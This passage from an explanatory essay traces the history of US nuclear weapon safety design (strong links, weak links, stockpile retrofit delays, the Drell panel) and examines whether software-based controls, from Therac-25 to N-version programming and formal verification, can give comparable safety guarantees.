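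None of these measures can reliably find a mistake that the designers, modellers and inspectors all share. Weaver expects that future accidents or studies may reveal manufacturing flaws, unintended effects of design choices, or accidents that experts had considered infeasible. Jones wants some capable scientists to be free to look for such problems without a fixed target, though managers may see this as unproductive overhead.

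People can also forget why a design is safe. Between the early 1990s and the mid-2000s, US laboratories designed no new weapons and lost much of their experience. Weaver reports that the engineers who then worked on the W76-1 had to track down the reasons for earlier design choices. Someone who did not know why a weak link was close to a strong link might move the weak link to save space.

### What one in a million means

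Nobody has observed the one-in-a-million figure as a frequency, and Brown and Takahashi call it "a simplifying assumption". It is still useful as a requirement because it rules out reliance on a single device that engineers can trust only to one in 1,000. Its validity as an estimate of risk depends on the design argument being correct.

Suppose that a weapon would detonate in one accident out of a million if the safety argument is sound, but in one out of 1,000 if the argument contains a hidden flaw. The chance of such a flaw cannot be calculated from the argument itself. If it is one in 1,000, the overall risk of detonation in an accident is about two in a million. If it is one in 100, the risk is about 11 in a million, and nearly all of that comes from the possible flaw.

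A range can express some of this uncertainty. In *Evidence Theory Representations for Loss of Assured Safety*, Helton and Brooks use two measures called belief and plausibility. Belief counts only the evidence that implies a loss of assured safety, while plausibility counts all the evidence compatible with one. In an invented example, a strong link fails at exactly 400 °C and is always as hot as the weak link. Experts give 90 per cent of their weight to the weak link failing at 180–250 °C, 9 per cent to 250–420 °C, and 1 per cent to 420–450 °C. The belief that the strong link will fail first is then 1 per cent, and the plausibility is 10 per cent. This range conveys the uncertainty better than a single number, but it still leaves out any cause of failure that the experts did not consider.

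Jones recommends pairing the design argument with a cautious numerical assessment. The public and regulators reasonably want to know how large the risk is, but Jones considers the design argument the better protection against gaps in knowledge. That seems right, mainly because engineers can check the design argument in pieces. If a sample weak link survives well past its specified temperature, they have found a definite fault in the argument and can fix it. They would learn much less from another ten years without an accidental detonation.

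### Conditions for the argument

The argument for assured safety is strong only if these conditions hold:

- The harm cannot happen without a few known parts, and designers can isolate or disable them.
- The system is safe when it stops working.
- The safe response follows from properties that engineers can measure and that the accident will not change.
- Nothing has to detect the danger, make a decision or supply power.
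- The parts fail in the right order when they are together in the finished system, even if the damage is uneven.
- No single cause defeats all the protections, and faults elsewhere cannot bypass them.
- Inspectors can confirm that the parts match the design when they are new and as they age.

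## Resistance and delay in the US stockpile

Assured safety protects only the weapons that engineers have built or rebuilt to provide it. Sandia had the main idea of ENDS by 1969, but nearly half of US nuclear weapons still lacked it at the start of 1990, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell. Most of the delay came from arguments about whether the older weapons were dangerous and whether fixing them was worth the money.

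### A bet at Sandia

In July 1966 Robert Peurifoy, a Sandia engineer, proposed safety devices that would need a unique signal instead of plain 28-volt current. Two years later Sandia put Stevens in charge of a new nuclear safety department. As Stevens remembers the terms, the department had about six engineers and two years of funding to improve safety by orders of magnitude, or it would go back to ordinary development work.

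A group under Stan Spray had combined the exclusion region, strong links and weak link into one concept by mid-1969. Sandia circulated a paper on it internally by the spring of 1970 and briefed the Defense Department that year. By about 1972 the concept was the standard approach for new designs.

In a parallel effort, Project CRESCENT, engineers studied how safe a bomb could be if safety came first. They wanted to keep even the conventional explosive from detonating in a crash. That would have made the bomb several inches wider and correspondingly heavier, and Stevens thought the Air Force would probably not want it. The project's electrical work was more useful and produced a ready/safe switch that needed a train of pulses.

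Stevens insisted that the engineers designing each weapon were responsible for its safety. His department developed safety concepts, promoted them and advised on their use, but it did not certify anyone's design. This kept responsibility with the people who made the design decisions, but it meant that the department had to rely on persuasion.

### The Fowler letter

Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. By the end of the year he had concluded that the bombs and missiles carried by aircraft were a high safety risk, and he proposed fitting ENDS to four older types of bomb.

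Sandia's senior managers heard the proposal on 1 February 1974. According to Stevens, their reactions ranged from indifference to open opposition. Two vice presidents, Tom Cook and Al Narath, successfully argued against a retrofit, saying it would suggest that Sandia's earlier work had been imperfect. They also thought that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones and that the money would be better spent on research.

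Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, then took the proposal to Major General Ernest Graves, who directed military applications at the civilian agency overseeing Sandia. Graves listened but did not commit himself. On 15 November 1974 Fowler put the warning in a letter. In it he proposed a joint programme with the Defense Department from 1975 to 1985 to retire or retrofit seven types of weapon and replace four others with new ones.

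Many of these weapons were on quick-reaction alert, loaded on aircraft that could take off at short notice. As interim measures, Fowler's letter also recommended telling the Secretary of Defense about the risk and limiting such alerts to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

Some people in the Defense Department called it the "Halloween letter". Stevens describes the response as mostly delay, through demands for a detailed safety study of each weapon. Graves visited Sandia with Don Cotter, a former Sandia employee who had become the Defense Department's senior official for atomic energy. They saw the collection of burned and crushed parts, and both reacted angrily, according to Stevens's second-hand account. Sandia kept giving the briefing, and about 5,000 people had heard it by 1990.

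Asking for studies was defensible, because Fowler wanted the government to retire, alter or replace eleven types of weapon, and Sandia could not estimate how likely any of them was to detonate in an accident. But such a study could take a long time, since Sandia's argument was that nobody could predict how the old parts would behave.

### Ten years to the first modification

In May 1975 the two agencies began a joint safety study of the whole stockpile. Stevens thought highly of its technical work, which settled on one definition of modern safety standards and ranked the weapons for repair. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ran a separate study of stockpile improvements at about the same time, but it left out accidental detonation because the agencies' study already covered it.

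In 1977 Richard Brodie, a retired Air Force colonel working for Peurifoy, turned the results into a schedule of retirements, retrofits and replacements. He designed it to fit within the planned capacity of the weapons factories. The Department of Energy sent the plan to the Defense Department in September 1978.

The Defense Department endorsed the aim in March 1979 but preferred replacing weapons to retrofitting them. It would consider a retrofit only if it did not interfere with making new weapons. On that basis, it accepted two of the proposed retrofits, asked for more study of ten other weapon systems and recommended leaving 17 out of the plan. Only three hardware retrofits eventually went ahead, although early retirements and changes in deployment achieved some of the plan's other aims.

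Money was also short. In April 1980 Sandia's president, Morgan Sparks, told a House committee that the budget left out the funds requested for the programme.

A presidential task group under William Clark reviewed the weapons programme in 1985. It noted that the technology to improve safety had existed since 1973 and found it "distressing that it took until 1984 to begin modifying weapons". By then the ten-year period in Fowler's letter was almost over.

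The journalist Eric Schlosser gives an outside account of this resistance in *Command and Control* (2013). Weaver cites the book for the claim that changes engineers considered urgent routinely took years or decades to get military approval and money from Congress. Stevens's history supports that claim but places the first refusal inside Sandia, nine months before Fowler's letter. Having just turned down its own engineers, the laboratory was in a weak position to accuse the military of neglect. Stevens took part in these events and was an ally of Peurifoy, and he admits that others may interpret some of them differently.

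### One strong link bypassed

The first weapon with ENDS was the B61-5 bomb, which entered the stockpile in 1977. The F-4, one of the aircraft assigned to carry it, was an older fighter-bomber that lacked the equipment to send the bomb all its arming signals after take-off. The Air Force's requirements therefore allowed ground crews to bypass one of the bomb's two strong links.

The proposed safety rules went further and called for the bypass to be in place from the moment crews loaded the bomb until the aircraft came off alert. Sandia objected in December 1977. Stray voltages had reached weapons on F-4s several times in the previous four years and had once operated a safety component.

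On an F-4 with the bypass in place, a bomb with the most modern safety system in the stockpile had only one effective strong link, so it could no longer combine two strong links to meet the one-in-a-million limit.

Sandia lost this argument too. A review team visited a NATO air base in West Germany and recommended approving the rules. Leon Smith, who represented Sandia, thought crews could wait until the last opportunity before take-off to bypass the link and still meet their deadline. Stevens believes the parties dropped the matter because the F-4 would soon lose its nuclear role. The episode also means that a count of weapons with ENDS can overstate how many had its full protection.

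### A convenient explanation for an expensive bomb

The B77 was going to be a new strategic bomb, designed by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and Sandia's California branch. By mid-1977 its cost had alarmed people throughout the weapons programme. Livermore blamed ENDS, Sandia's safety design, and complained that it was making new weapons too expensive. The government cancelled the bomb that December.

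Stevens calls ENDS a "convenient scapegoat" for the high cost, which he says later reviews traced to the many new technologies in the design. He had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the Drell panel also described ENDS as "relatively simple and inexpensive".

Livermore then developed safety devices of its own. Reviewers considered the first, an electronic logic circuit, weak in concept because a single event could bypass it. A later version was mechanical and needed a unique signal, and in 1980 Livermore chose it to replace one of the two strong links in the W84 cruise missile warhead. By then the laboratories were arguing more about who would design the parts than about the principles.

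### The missile on the alert bombers

Peurifoy's longest fight was over the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that strategic bombers carried on alert. Its W69 warhead did not have ENDS. Since 1974, safety specialists had repeatedly raised concerns about accidents such as a fire during engine-start drills or another aircraft crashing into a row of loaded bombers beside the runway.

In February 1988 Peurifoy, by then a Sandia vice president, invited the government's Nuclear Weapons Council to a briefing on the older weapons and received no reply. That July a Department of Energy review led by Gordon Moe concluded that "attention to safety has waned". Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, wrote to the department about the problem in April 1989, just before leaving the post. He had softened the draft and addressed it to a less senior official to preserve good relations, but he received no reply either.

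The breakthrough came partly through luck, when Senator John Glenn spent half a day at Sandia later that month while in New Mexico to campaign for a colleague. After hearing Peurifoy, Glenn asked whether the new Secretary of Energy, James Watkins, knew about this, and offered to raise it on a trip he and Watkins were about to take. Moe then received a contract to brief Watkins and the Secretary of Defense, Dick Cheney. Moe wanted Peurifoy there, but Peurifoy was on holiday in Texas, and his superior at first refused to pay for the journey.

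In May 1990 the *Washington Post* reported that the missiles were still on alert despite the laboratory directors' concerns. Cheney ordered them off the bombers in June and made the order permanent in December. Narath, who had opposed the retrofit plan in 1974, was by then Sandia's president and one of the directors who had testified. Stevens calls the idea that the directors caused the decision "nonsensical" and gives more credit to Peurifoy and Moe.

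A joint study by the two departments, published in July 1990, found the missile's safety inadequate. It is the best single piece of evidence that the critics were right. The Clark and Moe reviews did not independently confirm Sandia's view, because the Clark group had relied on a case study by Brodie and Peurifoy was the Moe review's technical adviser. The joint study reached its finding even though a Defense Department official had insisted on numerical risk estimates, which Sandia had long argued nobody could make for such hardware. But it was not fully independent either, because Sandia's risk analysts did much of the work.

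### The Drell panel

In June 1990 the House committee asked Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes to review weapon safety. They reported in December that 52 per cent of the stockpile had ENDS. Only 25 per cent had insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off in a crash or fire and so reduces the risk of scattering plutonium.

The panel said that weapons without ENDS did not meet the safety criteria the government had adopted in 1968. It saw "no technical reasons" for further delay and recommended fitting ENDS to every weapon. It also recommended that bombs and cruise missiles carried by aircraft have insensitive explosive and fire-resistant pits, which are designed to contain molten plutonium in a fuel fire for several hours.

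In the previous three years, faster computers had also made three-dimensional simulations possible, and these showed that some warheads carried a greater risk of an unintended nuclear detonation than designers had believed. The government quickly modified some artillery shells because of concerns like this, and the panel praised the speed of that work. It was much less satisfied with the handling of the SRAM-A missile. It argued that taking the missile off alert was not enough if the Air Force kept it in reserve, because crews would then load it during a crisis, under great stress.

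The hardest case was the W88, a new warhead for the Trident II submarine missile. It had ENDS, but it used conventional high explosive and sat close to a rocket motor whose propellant could detonate. The panel worried about an accident while crews were loading a missile with its warheads attached. In 1983 the Navy had wanted to carry eight of these warheads as far as possible, and switching to insensitive explosive would have meant accepting one of these losses:

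- a modest reduction in the yield of each warhead
- a range shorter by perhaps 10 per cent
- seven warheads on each missile instead of eight

A safer propellant in the third stage would have reduced the maximum range by less than 4 per cent. The panel recommended an immediate policy review but did not tell the government which choice to make. It also noted that crews could avoid this danger by attaching the warheads after the missile was in its launch tube.

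Much of the report concerned the organisations involved. The military service that used a weapon always chaired its safety group, and most members reported to that service, so an officer who raised an awkward problem could damage their own career. The panel proposed separate "red teams" to challenge each design, with direct access to senior officials. In a dispute, it wanted the burden of proof to fall on a weapon's supporters, who would have to show that it was safe.

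### How the objections held up

Concerns about reliability do not explain the delay after 1977. The military had worried since the 1950s that every added switch could turn a weapon into a dud, and that logic is sound. But the services were accepting ENDS in new weapons while resisting it in old ones, and they would probably have resisted it in both if they thought it made weapons unreliable.

Building ENDS into a new weapon was fairly cheap, but Weaver writes that fully retrofitting existing weapons would have required expensive measures, and that both the Defense Department and the laboratories balked at them. Their objection was reasonable, though it was an argument about priorities. Brodie had planned the retrofit work to fit the factories' capacity, and the Defense Department chose to use that capacity for new weapons first.

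Loading fewer bombers would have left fewer weapons able to survive a surprise attack. Cheney took the SRAM-A off alert as the Cold War was ending, so his decision does not show that the country could have done without the missile in 1975. The F-4 case is clearer, because Smith's alternative would have kept the second strong link in use for nearly the whole alert and still met the deadline.

As Kidder told Congress in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, the record of avoiding accidental nuclear detonations was perfect. Some early warnings had been too pessimistic. Weaver, again citing Schlosser, describes a 1950s study of weapons loaded on aircraft. It put the chance of an accidental detonation in each decade at one in five for a hydrogen bomb and 100 per cent for an atomic bomb, and the forecast for the atomic bomb was plainly wrong.

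But 32 accidents were far too few to test a limit of one in a million per accident. Weapons 1,000 times more likely to detonate than the limit allowed would still have had about a 97 per cent chance of going through all 32 without a nuclear detonation.

The Defense Department's actual policy was to wait for replacement weapons, so the results of this approach are the easiest to judge. The share of the stockpile with ENDS rose from zero to 52 per cent in about 13 years, or roughly four percentage points a year. At that pace, the rest would have taken until about 2002. The policy also depended on new weapons arriving on time, and some, like the B77, never arrived. The Drell panel found that many old weapons were still in the stockpile because officials had been expecting replacements.

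The delay did not lead to an accidental detonation, but a risk of this kind usually causes no accident even when it is a bad one to take. Sandia's critics never produced evidence that the old parts would fail safely. The closest they came was the opinion of Harold Smith, an Air Force consultant who reviewed the question in the early 1980s. He argued that short circuits to ground would cut off power to the sensitive parts, but the burned-board tests had already undermined that assumption.

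### Retirement finished the job

In January 1991 the stockpile still contained many weapons that did not meet the criteria, and the end of the Cold War removed the need for many of them. President George H. W. Bush announced large reductions that September. Three senators thought the cuts were important enough to safety that they requested a new assessment, which appeared as an update to *Assessment of the safety of US nuclear weapons*.

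Smith became the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy in 1993. In March 1994 he told Congress that the stockpile was becoming safer "simply because we are retiring older weapons". Mello (1995) quotes this statement in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* to argue that no further design changes were warranted. Those who had wanted to wait could claim they had been partly right, but nobody in 1975 could have planned on the collapse of the Soviet Union.

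Defense Secretary Cheney and Energy Secretary Watkins signed a joint policy on weapon safety in 1991, as the Drell panel had recommended. Their departments had set up a committee in 1989 to bring safety problems to senior officials. In 1994 the departments merged it into a more general committee, over the objection of one of its original members.

### What the laboratories forgot

The United States then stopped producing new weapons and ended underground nuclear tests, according to the Department of Defense. Its engineers turned to extending the lives of existing weapons. This ended the practice of waiting for replacements, but it also stopped designers from teaching their successors as they had before.

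Peurifoy retired in April 1991. Later that year Sandia reorganised and replaced its nuclear safety department with a larger centre under a materials scientist who had led a respected accident investigation but had never developed a weapon. Stevens, who had retired in 1985, was dismayed. He may have been defending his old department, but his worry was reasonable. Brodie's 1987 overview of the safety programme, which Stevens considered the best, contained no references. Stevens returned as a consultant and spent years tracking down documents so that later engineers could find the evidence.

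The W76-1's engineers had trouble tracing old design decisions, so Weaver recommends that each laboratory keep detailed records and enough experienced staff to understand them.

### Life extension instead of new weapons

The W76-1 was the first of the new generation of refurbished weapons. Physics Today's *Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities* describes a programme to give the warhead a new arming, fuzing and firing unit and keep it in service until 2040 or later. The programme covered a large part of the deployed force, since W76s made up about 500 of the 890 warheads on US submarines at the time. Weaver considers the new generation's strong links and weak links much more sophisticated than the first ones.

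The B61-12 bomb also received new strong links and weak links and other small improvements. Planners dropped more substantial safety proposals because of their projected cost and development time. Weaver expects this to happen again. A single programme has a fixed budget and delivery date, so it can rarely pay for a new safety technology that needs years of research. Sandia tries to address this by funding some long-term research separately.

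The W88 never received the redesign the Drell panel had raised as a possibility. Its recent refurbishment, Alteration 370, renewed the conventional explosive instead of replacing it with the insensitive kind. The Navy therefore kept the range and payload it had chosen in 1983, along with the associated risk of scattering plutonium.

The W87-1, which will replace the W78 on land-based missiles, was still in development when Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's unique role in nuclear deterrence* described the programme. After a design review, managers postponed two tests of the whole system, moved one forward and cancelled another that would not have added useful data.

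Some outside experts see little urgency in further safety work. At a 2012 workshop summarised by the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), participants were generally not much worried about the safety of existing warheads and were more concerned about security. One said safety "is not something I lose sleep over". A few still saw a benefit in safer designs, especially for the workers who assemble and dismantle warheads at Pantex.

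### Does every weapon now have ENDS?

Every weapon in the US stockpile probably has two independent strong links in each firing set, although the Department of Defense did not say so outright in 2020. It stated that all US warheads meet the safety criteria for both normal and abnormal environments, and that modern requirements call for the two links. It also acknowledged that "not all warhead types incorporate every available safety feature".

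ENDS was Sandia's standard approach for new designs by about 1972, and the W76, W78 and W80 entered service later, between 1979 and 1984. Atomic Archive lists all three with ENDS. Of the three, it lists only the W80 with insensitive high explosive, which is consistent with the Defense Department's explanation that this explosive is too heavy and bulky for some weapons. The remaining safety differences between warheads therefore seem to be mainly in how well they would keep plutonium from spreading after an accident.

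## Whether ordinary software can have a strong link

Designers of US nuclear warheads have largely kept software out of the parts that prevent an accidental detonation. Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, an essay by the computer scientist Nancy Leveson, credits the warheads' safety record partly to their simple mechanical systems. Designers of medical machines, aircraft and spacecraft can rarely avoid software.

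If a program were itself the strong link, dangerous energy would stay blocked only while the program ran correctly. Alternatively, a physical device could block the energy while the program only sent it signals, as ordinary computers do when they carry a unique signal to a warhead.

### A radiation machine that relied on software

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which it gave patients massive overdoses. Some died and others were seriously injured. Hospitals in the United States and Canada had only 11 of the machines.

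The Therac-25 could treat patients directly with a weak electron beam or use a much stronger one to make X-rays. The strong beam was safe only with the right equipment in its path. In a presentation of Leveson and Turner's paper, Feitelson traces the machine's overdoses to race conditions in reading the operator's input. A race condition is an error whose effect depends on which of two tasks finishes first. For example, if an operator corrects an entry while a machine is still setting up, one part of the program may use the old entry and another part the new one.

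The older Therac-20 contained the same software error that was implicated in the Therac-25 deaths at Tyler, Texas. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the Therac-20's hardware interlocks limited the harm. The Therac-25 used software in place of those interlocks. The two machines differed in other ways, but accidents rarely provide a closer comparison of the same error with and without a physical barrier.

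A hardware interlock can block an unsafe beam regardless of why the software commanded it, although it is not a full strong link because it does not require a unique signal. Engineers therefore do not have to find every programming error first, which matters because tests can easily miss an error that depends on timing. If an error appeared in one treatment out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 treatments would have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it.

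Adding a hardware backup does not help much if the backup depends on the same software. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written some 30 years after the accidents, Leveson reports that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. A single programming error could then both turn on the radiation beam and disable the backup.

### A gas furnace

In their 1998 paper, *Predictable Safety in the Control of High Consequence Systems*, Covan and Cooper applied Sandia's approach to a gas furnace's control system. They used the furnace to illustrate isolation, incompatibility and inoperability, and contrasted these with conventional practice. They wanted to prevent inadvertent release of energy under both ordinary operating stresses and accidents.

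A furnace is a good candidate for isolation because it is safe when the gas is off. In a hypothetical design, a shut valve isolates the gas, and a mechanical discriminator opens the valve only when it receives a unique signal. In a fire, a piece of solder melts and lets a spring close the valve permanently.

The solder provides permanent isolation rather than inoperability, so it only resembles a weak link. A warhead cannot detonate without its firing set, but gas from a broken pipe can burn without any part of the furnace. The design therefore protects only against gas that has to pass through the valve.

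Retries are also a problem. ACHR News' *Furnace Controller Phobia* explains that most furnace controllers try two or three times to light the burners before locking the system out. If a safety device trips during heating, the controller shuts the furnace down and then tries to relight it. Retrying helps keep a house warm, but a strong link that allows only one try would lock after the first wrong event.

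A furnace also has to start many times a day with nobody present. Its controller would have to store the unique signal or get it from the thermostat, so a fault might release it. A warhead's operator can keep the signal in a separate component because the weapon needs it only once. A furnace could still use a discriminator to reject stray electricity, but receiving the signal would not mean that a person had just decided to turn on the gas.

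### Assuming that the software has already failed

McGovney and Jensen, two Sandia engineers, found a way to use software without estimating how often it fails. Their paper, *Secure Embedded System Design Methodologies for Military Cryptographic Systems* (2016), considers devices that should operate external equipment only after receiving a valid password. Engineers have plenty of data on how hardware fails but much less for software, so McGovney and Jensen assume that the software fails with probability 1 and leave the final check to simple hardware.

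The design has two processors and a comparator, a circuit that checks whether the processors' outputs match. The software only copies data to the comparator and contains no instructions about which output lines to switch on or in what order. The data are useless without a password that the system does not store.

Each processor combines the password with its own fixed phrase and runs the result through a hash function, a calculation that produces a random-looking string of bits. It uses this string as a mask to uncover its stored data, flipping each bit of the data where the mask has a 1. This operation is called exclusive-or, and doing it twice with the same mask restores the original.

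An invented four-bit example shows the effect. The correct output is 0001.

| | Processor A | Processor B |
|---|---|---|
| Mask from the correct password | 0110 | 1011 |
| Stored data | 0111 | 1010 |
| Output with the correct password | 0001 | 0001 |
| Output if the software sends the stored data as they are | 0111 | 1010 |

If a fault makes both processors send their stored data, the outputs differ. The comparator then clears all outputs and locks, and neither processor can unlock it. Unlocking it requires a full reset, including a hardware self-test.

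This arrangement protects against a common weakness of paired computers. Two processors running the same program may make the same mistake, and an ordinary comparator would accept their matching outputs. Here the stored data differ, so the same mistake produces different outputs.

In slides with the same title as the paper, McGovney distinguishes access control from enablement. With access control, the device already contains everything it needs to perform the operation, and a check determines whether it may go ahead, so a fault that skips the check can start the operation. With enablement, part of the necessary information is outside the device, so skipping the check is not enough to start the operation. The separate component that holds a warhead's unique signal works the same way.

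### How much the comparator can guarantee

A fault might also make both processors uncover their data with a wrong password. Their outputs would then be effectively random, and each bit would have a one-in-two chance of matching. The chance that all the bits match is:

- (1/2)¹⁶, or 1 in 65,536, for a 16-bit output
- (1/2)³², or about 1 in 4.3 billion, for a 32-bit output

A match is dangerous only if the matching data also form the right command. If only one of the 65,536 possible 16-bit values would operate the equipment, the chance falls to about 1 in 4.3 billion. But if the equipment responds to only one of the 16 lines, half of all matching values will switch it on, and the chance is 1 in 131,072.

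The lock matters as much as the number of bits. If the comparator allowed unlimited tries and the processors sent 1,000 random pairs a second, a 16-bit match would take about a minute on average, and a 32-bit match about 50 days.

Assuming randomness is better justified here than in most accident calculations, because the designers chose a hash function whose outputs look random. Cooper and colleagues checked whether exclusive-or mixing could combine two poor patterns into a real unique signal, and found the risk minimal. Their result is reassuring about the operation but does not cover McGovney and Jensen's hardware.

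The calculation does not apply to a fault that bypasses the hash function. If a voltage surge set every output line of both processors to "on", the outputs would match no matter how many lines there were. This fault could not produce a command that needs some lines on and others off, and a command with several steps would be even harder to produce by accident.

Hardware failures also limit the benefit of extra bits. The comparator has two mismatch detectors side by side, so that one broken detector cannot hide an error, and two blocking gates in a row, so that one broken gate cannot let bad data through. If the hardware still let a wrong command through once in 100,000 faults, going from 16 bits to 32 would reduce the total risk only from about 2.5 to 1 in 100,000.

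The comparator does the same job as a strong link's discriminator, but it is an electronic circuit, and nobody can predict how it will behave once burned or crushed. A short circuit downstream of it could also power the equipment directly. The comparator can protect against software errors in hardware that still works. Its output would have to go to a rugged switch in an energy barrier to provide protection in a fire.

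### Commands that alternate between software and hardware

*Command Interleaving for Environment Induced Fault Mitigation in High Consequence Embedded Software* (Williams, 2026) deals with physical disturbances that leave a processor running but make it do the wrong thing. For example, a charged particle can flip a bit in memory. The processor may then reset, stop or report an error, but it may also keep running and execute a valid instruction that nobody intended.

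Williams, who also works at Sandia, describes two particularly dangerous results. In a "jump-ahead" fault, a corrupted address sends the processor straight to the code that starts the dangerous operation. In a "wrong path" fault, a corrupted bit makes a failed check look successful. Adding more checks does not necessarily help, because the last one may report its result through a single bit that could itself be corrupted.

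The method is for operations that must happen at most once and only with human authorisation, such as opening the outer door of a space station's airlock. Williams rules out automatic retries because, if the confirmation gets lost, a computer may repeat an operation that has already succeeded, just as a shop may charge a card twice for one purchase.

In command interleaving, the hardware moves through four states, and the software can advance it only after receiving information from outside. For an airlock, the sequence might be:

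| Hardware state | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Unconfigurable | Nothing yet, and the door controller cannot accept settings |
| Configurable but not configured | An astronaut has authorised the opening, and the software has enabled the controller |
| Configured | Sensors show that the inner door is closed and the pressures are equal, and the software has loaded the settings |
| Initiating | A final command has arrived, the software's checks have passed, and the controller has received the last codes |

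The software has seven states of its own. It waits for authorisation, makes the hardware configurable, looks for the right conditions, configures the hardware, waits for the command, checks that all three messages arrived, and starts the operation. Williams wants the messages to come from at least two independent sources and to contain data that the hardware needs. The system should not store authorisation codes.

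If a short circuit makes the controller configurable and a flipped bit then sends the software to its final step, the door still does not open, because the controller has neither the right settings nor the codes. Williams goes through the possible starting states in this way and concludes that opening the door would take at least three independent faults.

This argument is weakest where the system must store data until they are needed. For operations authorised in advance, Williams allows a timer to give the final command. A timer inside the device can supply the final codes only if the device has stored them, and a fault might then release them. The protection also decreases as the sequence goes on, because once the hardware is configured, only the data in the final command are missing.

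### When one event causes several faults

Williams also gives a formula for a simpler case, in which a disturbance wrongly turns on both a signal and the bit that enables the hardware to respond to it. The chance is:

P(both) = P(enable) × 2P(signal) = 2P²

The factor of 2 appears because either of two circuit elements can produce the false signal. The last step assumes that same-sized elements on a chip are equally likely to flip, so P(enable) and P(signal) are both P. If P is 1 in 10,000, the chance of both faults is 1 in 50 million.

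Equal probabilities do not make the faults independent. Identical circuit elements in a row might each be equally likely to flip, even if a single disturbance usually flips two neighbours together. Williams points out that the two elements are the same size, face the same way and lie in the same plane. These similarities support equal probabilities, but they are also reasons to expect one disturbance to affect both.

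Even a little dependence can greatly raise the chance of both failures happening together. If the event that turns on the enable bit also produces the false signal one time in 100, that chance is about one in a million, or 50 times the formula's result.

Spray and Cooper's warning against treating accident responses as random applies to Williams's formula. The formula may be reasonable for widely scattered charged particles, but much less so for a lightning strike, a voltage drop or a fire, which can disturb a whole circuit.

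A single accident can cause several faults, as Goldsboro showed, so a system that takes three faults to fail could still fail in fewer than three accidents. Williams claims protection only against two independent faults that still let the software run, and excludes deliberate attacks.

The method's better protections do not depend on the formula. Williams recommends enabling the hardware with two signals, one that must go high and one that must go low, so that a disturbance pushing both in the same direction would not enable it. Keeping the final section of code out of working memory until the sensors detect the right conditions also helps, because a processor cannot jump to code that is not in memory.

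### Independently written programs with the same errors

Another approach is to have several teams write the same program and use the output that most versions agree on, in the hope that different programmers will make different mistakes. In the 1980s Swedish State Railways used two programs to control traffic near Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the results differed. Turning the signals red is safe, but it won't happen if both programs make the same mistake.

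*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a test of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defence problem and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more and compared its 241 outputs per test with those of a carefully checked reference program.

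Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests. Knight and Leveson put the difference at about 100 standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

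In their published counts, an average program failed on about 700 tests in a million, which is within a limit of one in 1,000 for a single safety subsystem. If failures had been independent, an average pair would have failed together on about 0.4 tests in a million. The actual average was about 13, or 13 times a limit of one in a million for a pair of subsystems. The two programs may sometimes have given different wrong answers, which a comparator could catch, so it would have missed at most about 13 failures in a million tests on average.

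Writing the programs at two universities did not prevent shared failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected overlap would have been about 0.3 tests.

Some of the shared errors came from gaps in mathematical knowledge. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. More than one programmer tested whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that they also do at 180 degrees. About half of all the errors found involved at least two programs. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which earlier use had already helped to correct.

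Students wrote these programs, and the problem was small, so the numbers may not apply to commercial software. The direction of the result held up when Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. Of 69 programs in three programming languages, 48 passed the initial tests. At least two of these failed the same test on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many used the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

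Majority voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, while the average across all possible groups of three was 131. Most of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of the original total. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because a majority of their members shared an error.

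Identical copies of a program are even less useful against programming errors. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes an Airbus A330 that landed at Taipei in June 2020. All three primary flight control computers failed almost at once on touchdown, and the aircraft lost its automatic brakes, ground spoilers and thrust reversers. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had been through more than 8.7 million flight cycles without another known failure of this kind.

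Using several programs can make a system more reliable, but designers cannot multiply the programs' failure rates to claim a strong link's level of safety, because the programs may share errors. These errors may also be hard to find in advance. Ashmore and colleagues, who work at Britain's defence laboratory, conclude that no reliable method can entirely remove the risk of a shared software failure.

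### What a proof establishes

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a design has a stated property in every case the model covers, so it suits requirements about what a system must never do. *Formal Verification of High-Consequence Controls*, by Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues, describes work at Sandia on digital controls for nuclear weapons and other critical systems. It points out that testing can show that a control works but not that it will never fail dangerously.

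Armstrong and colleagues' method starts with a simple model in which the safety property is easy to see. A model of the airlock might have only two states, open and closed, and a rule that the door opens only after authorisation. Engineers then add details in stages, such as sensors, timers and circuits. At each stage they must meet "proof obligations", which require them to prove that the new details do not permit anything the simpler model ruled out. If they meet them all, the detailed design keeps the original safety property.

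A proof about a program normally assumes that the hardware works as specified. It may show that the program never opens a door without authorisation, but it does not cover a processor that skips an instruction or a short circuit that powers the door's motor.

Engineers can include some hardware faults in the model. Suppose a three-bit register holds 000 to keep the door closed, and the door opens only when the register holds 111. Flipping one or two bits can turn 000 into six other values. Checking all six shows that none is 111, which proves that two flips cannot open the door. A voltage surge that set every bit to 1 would open it, but the proof would still be correct because it covered only up to two flips.

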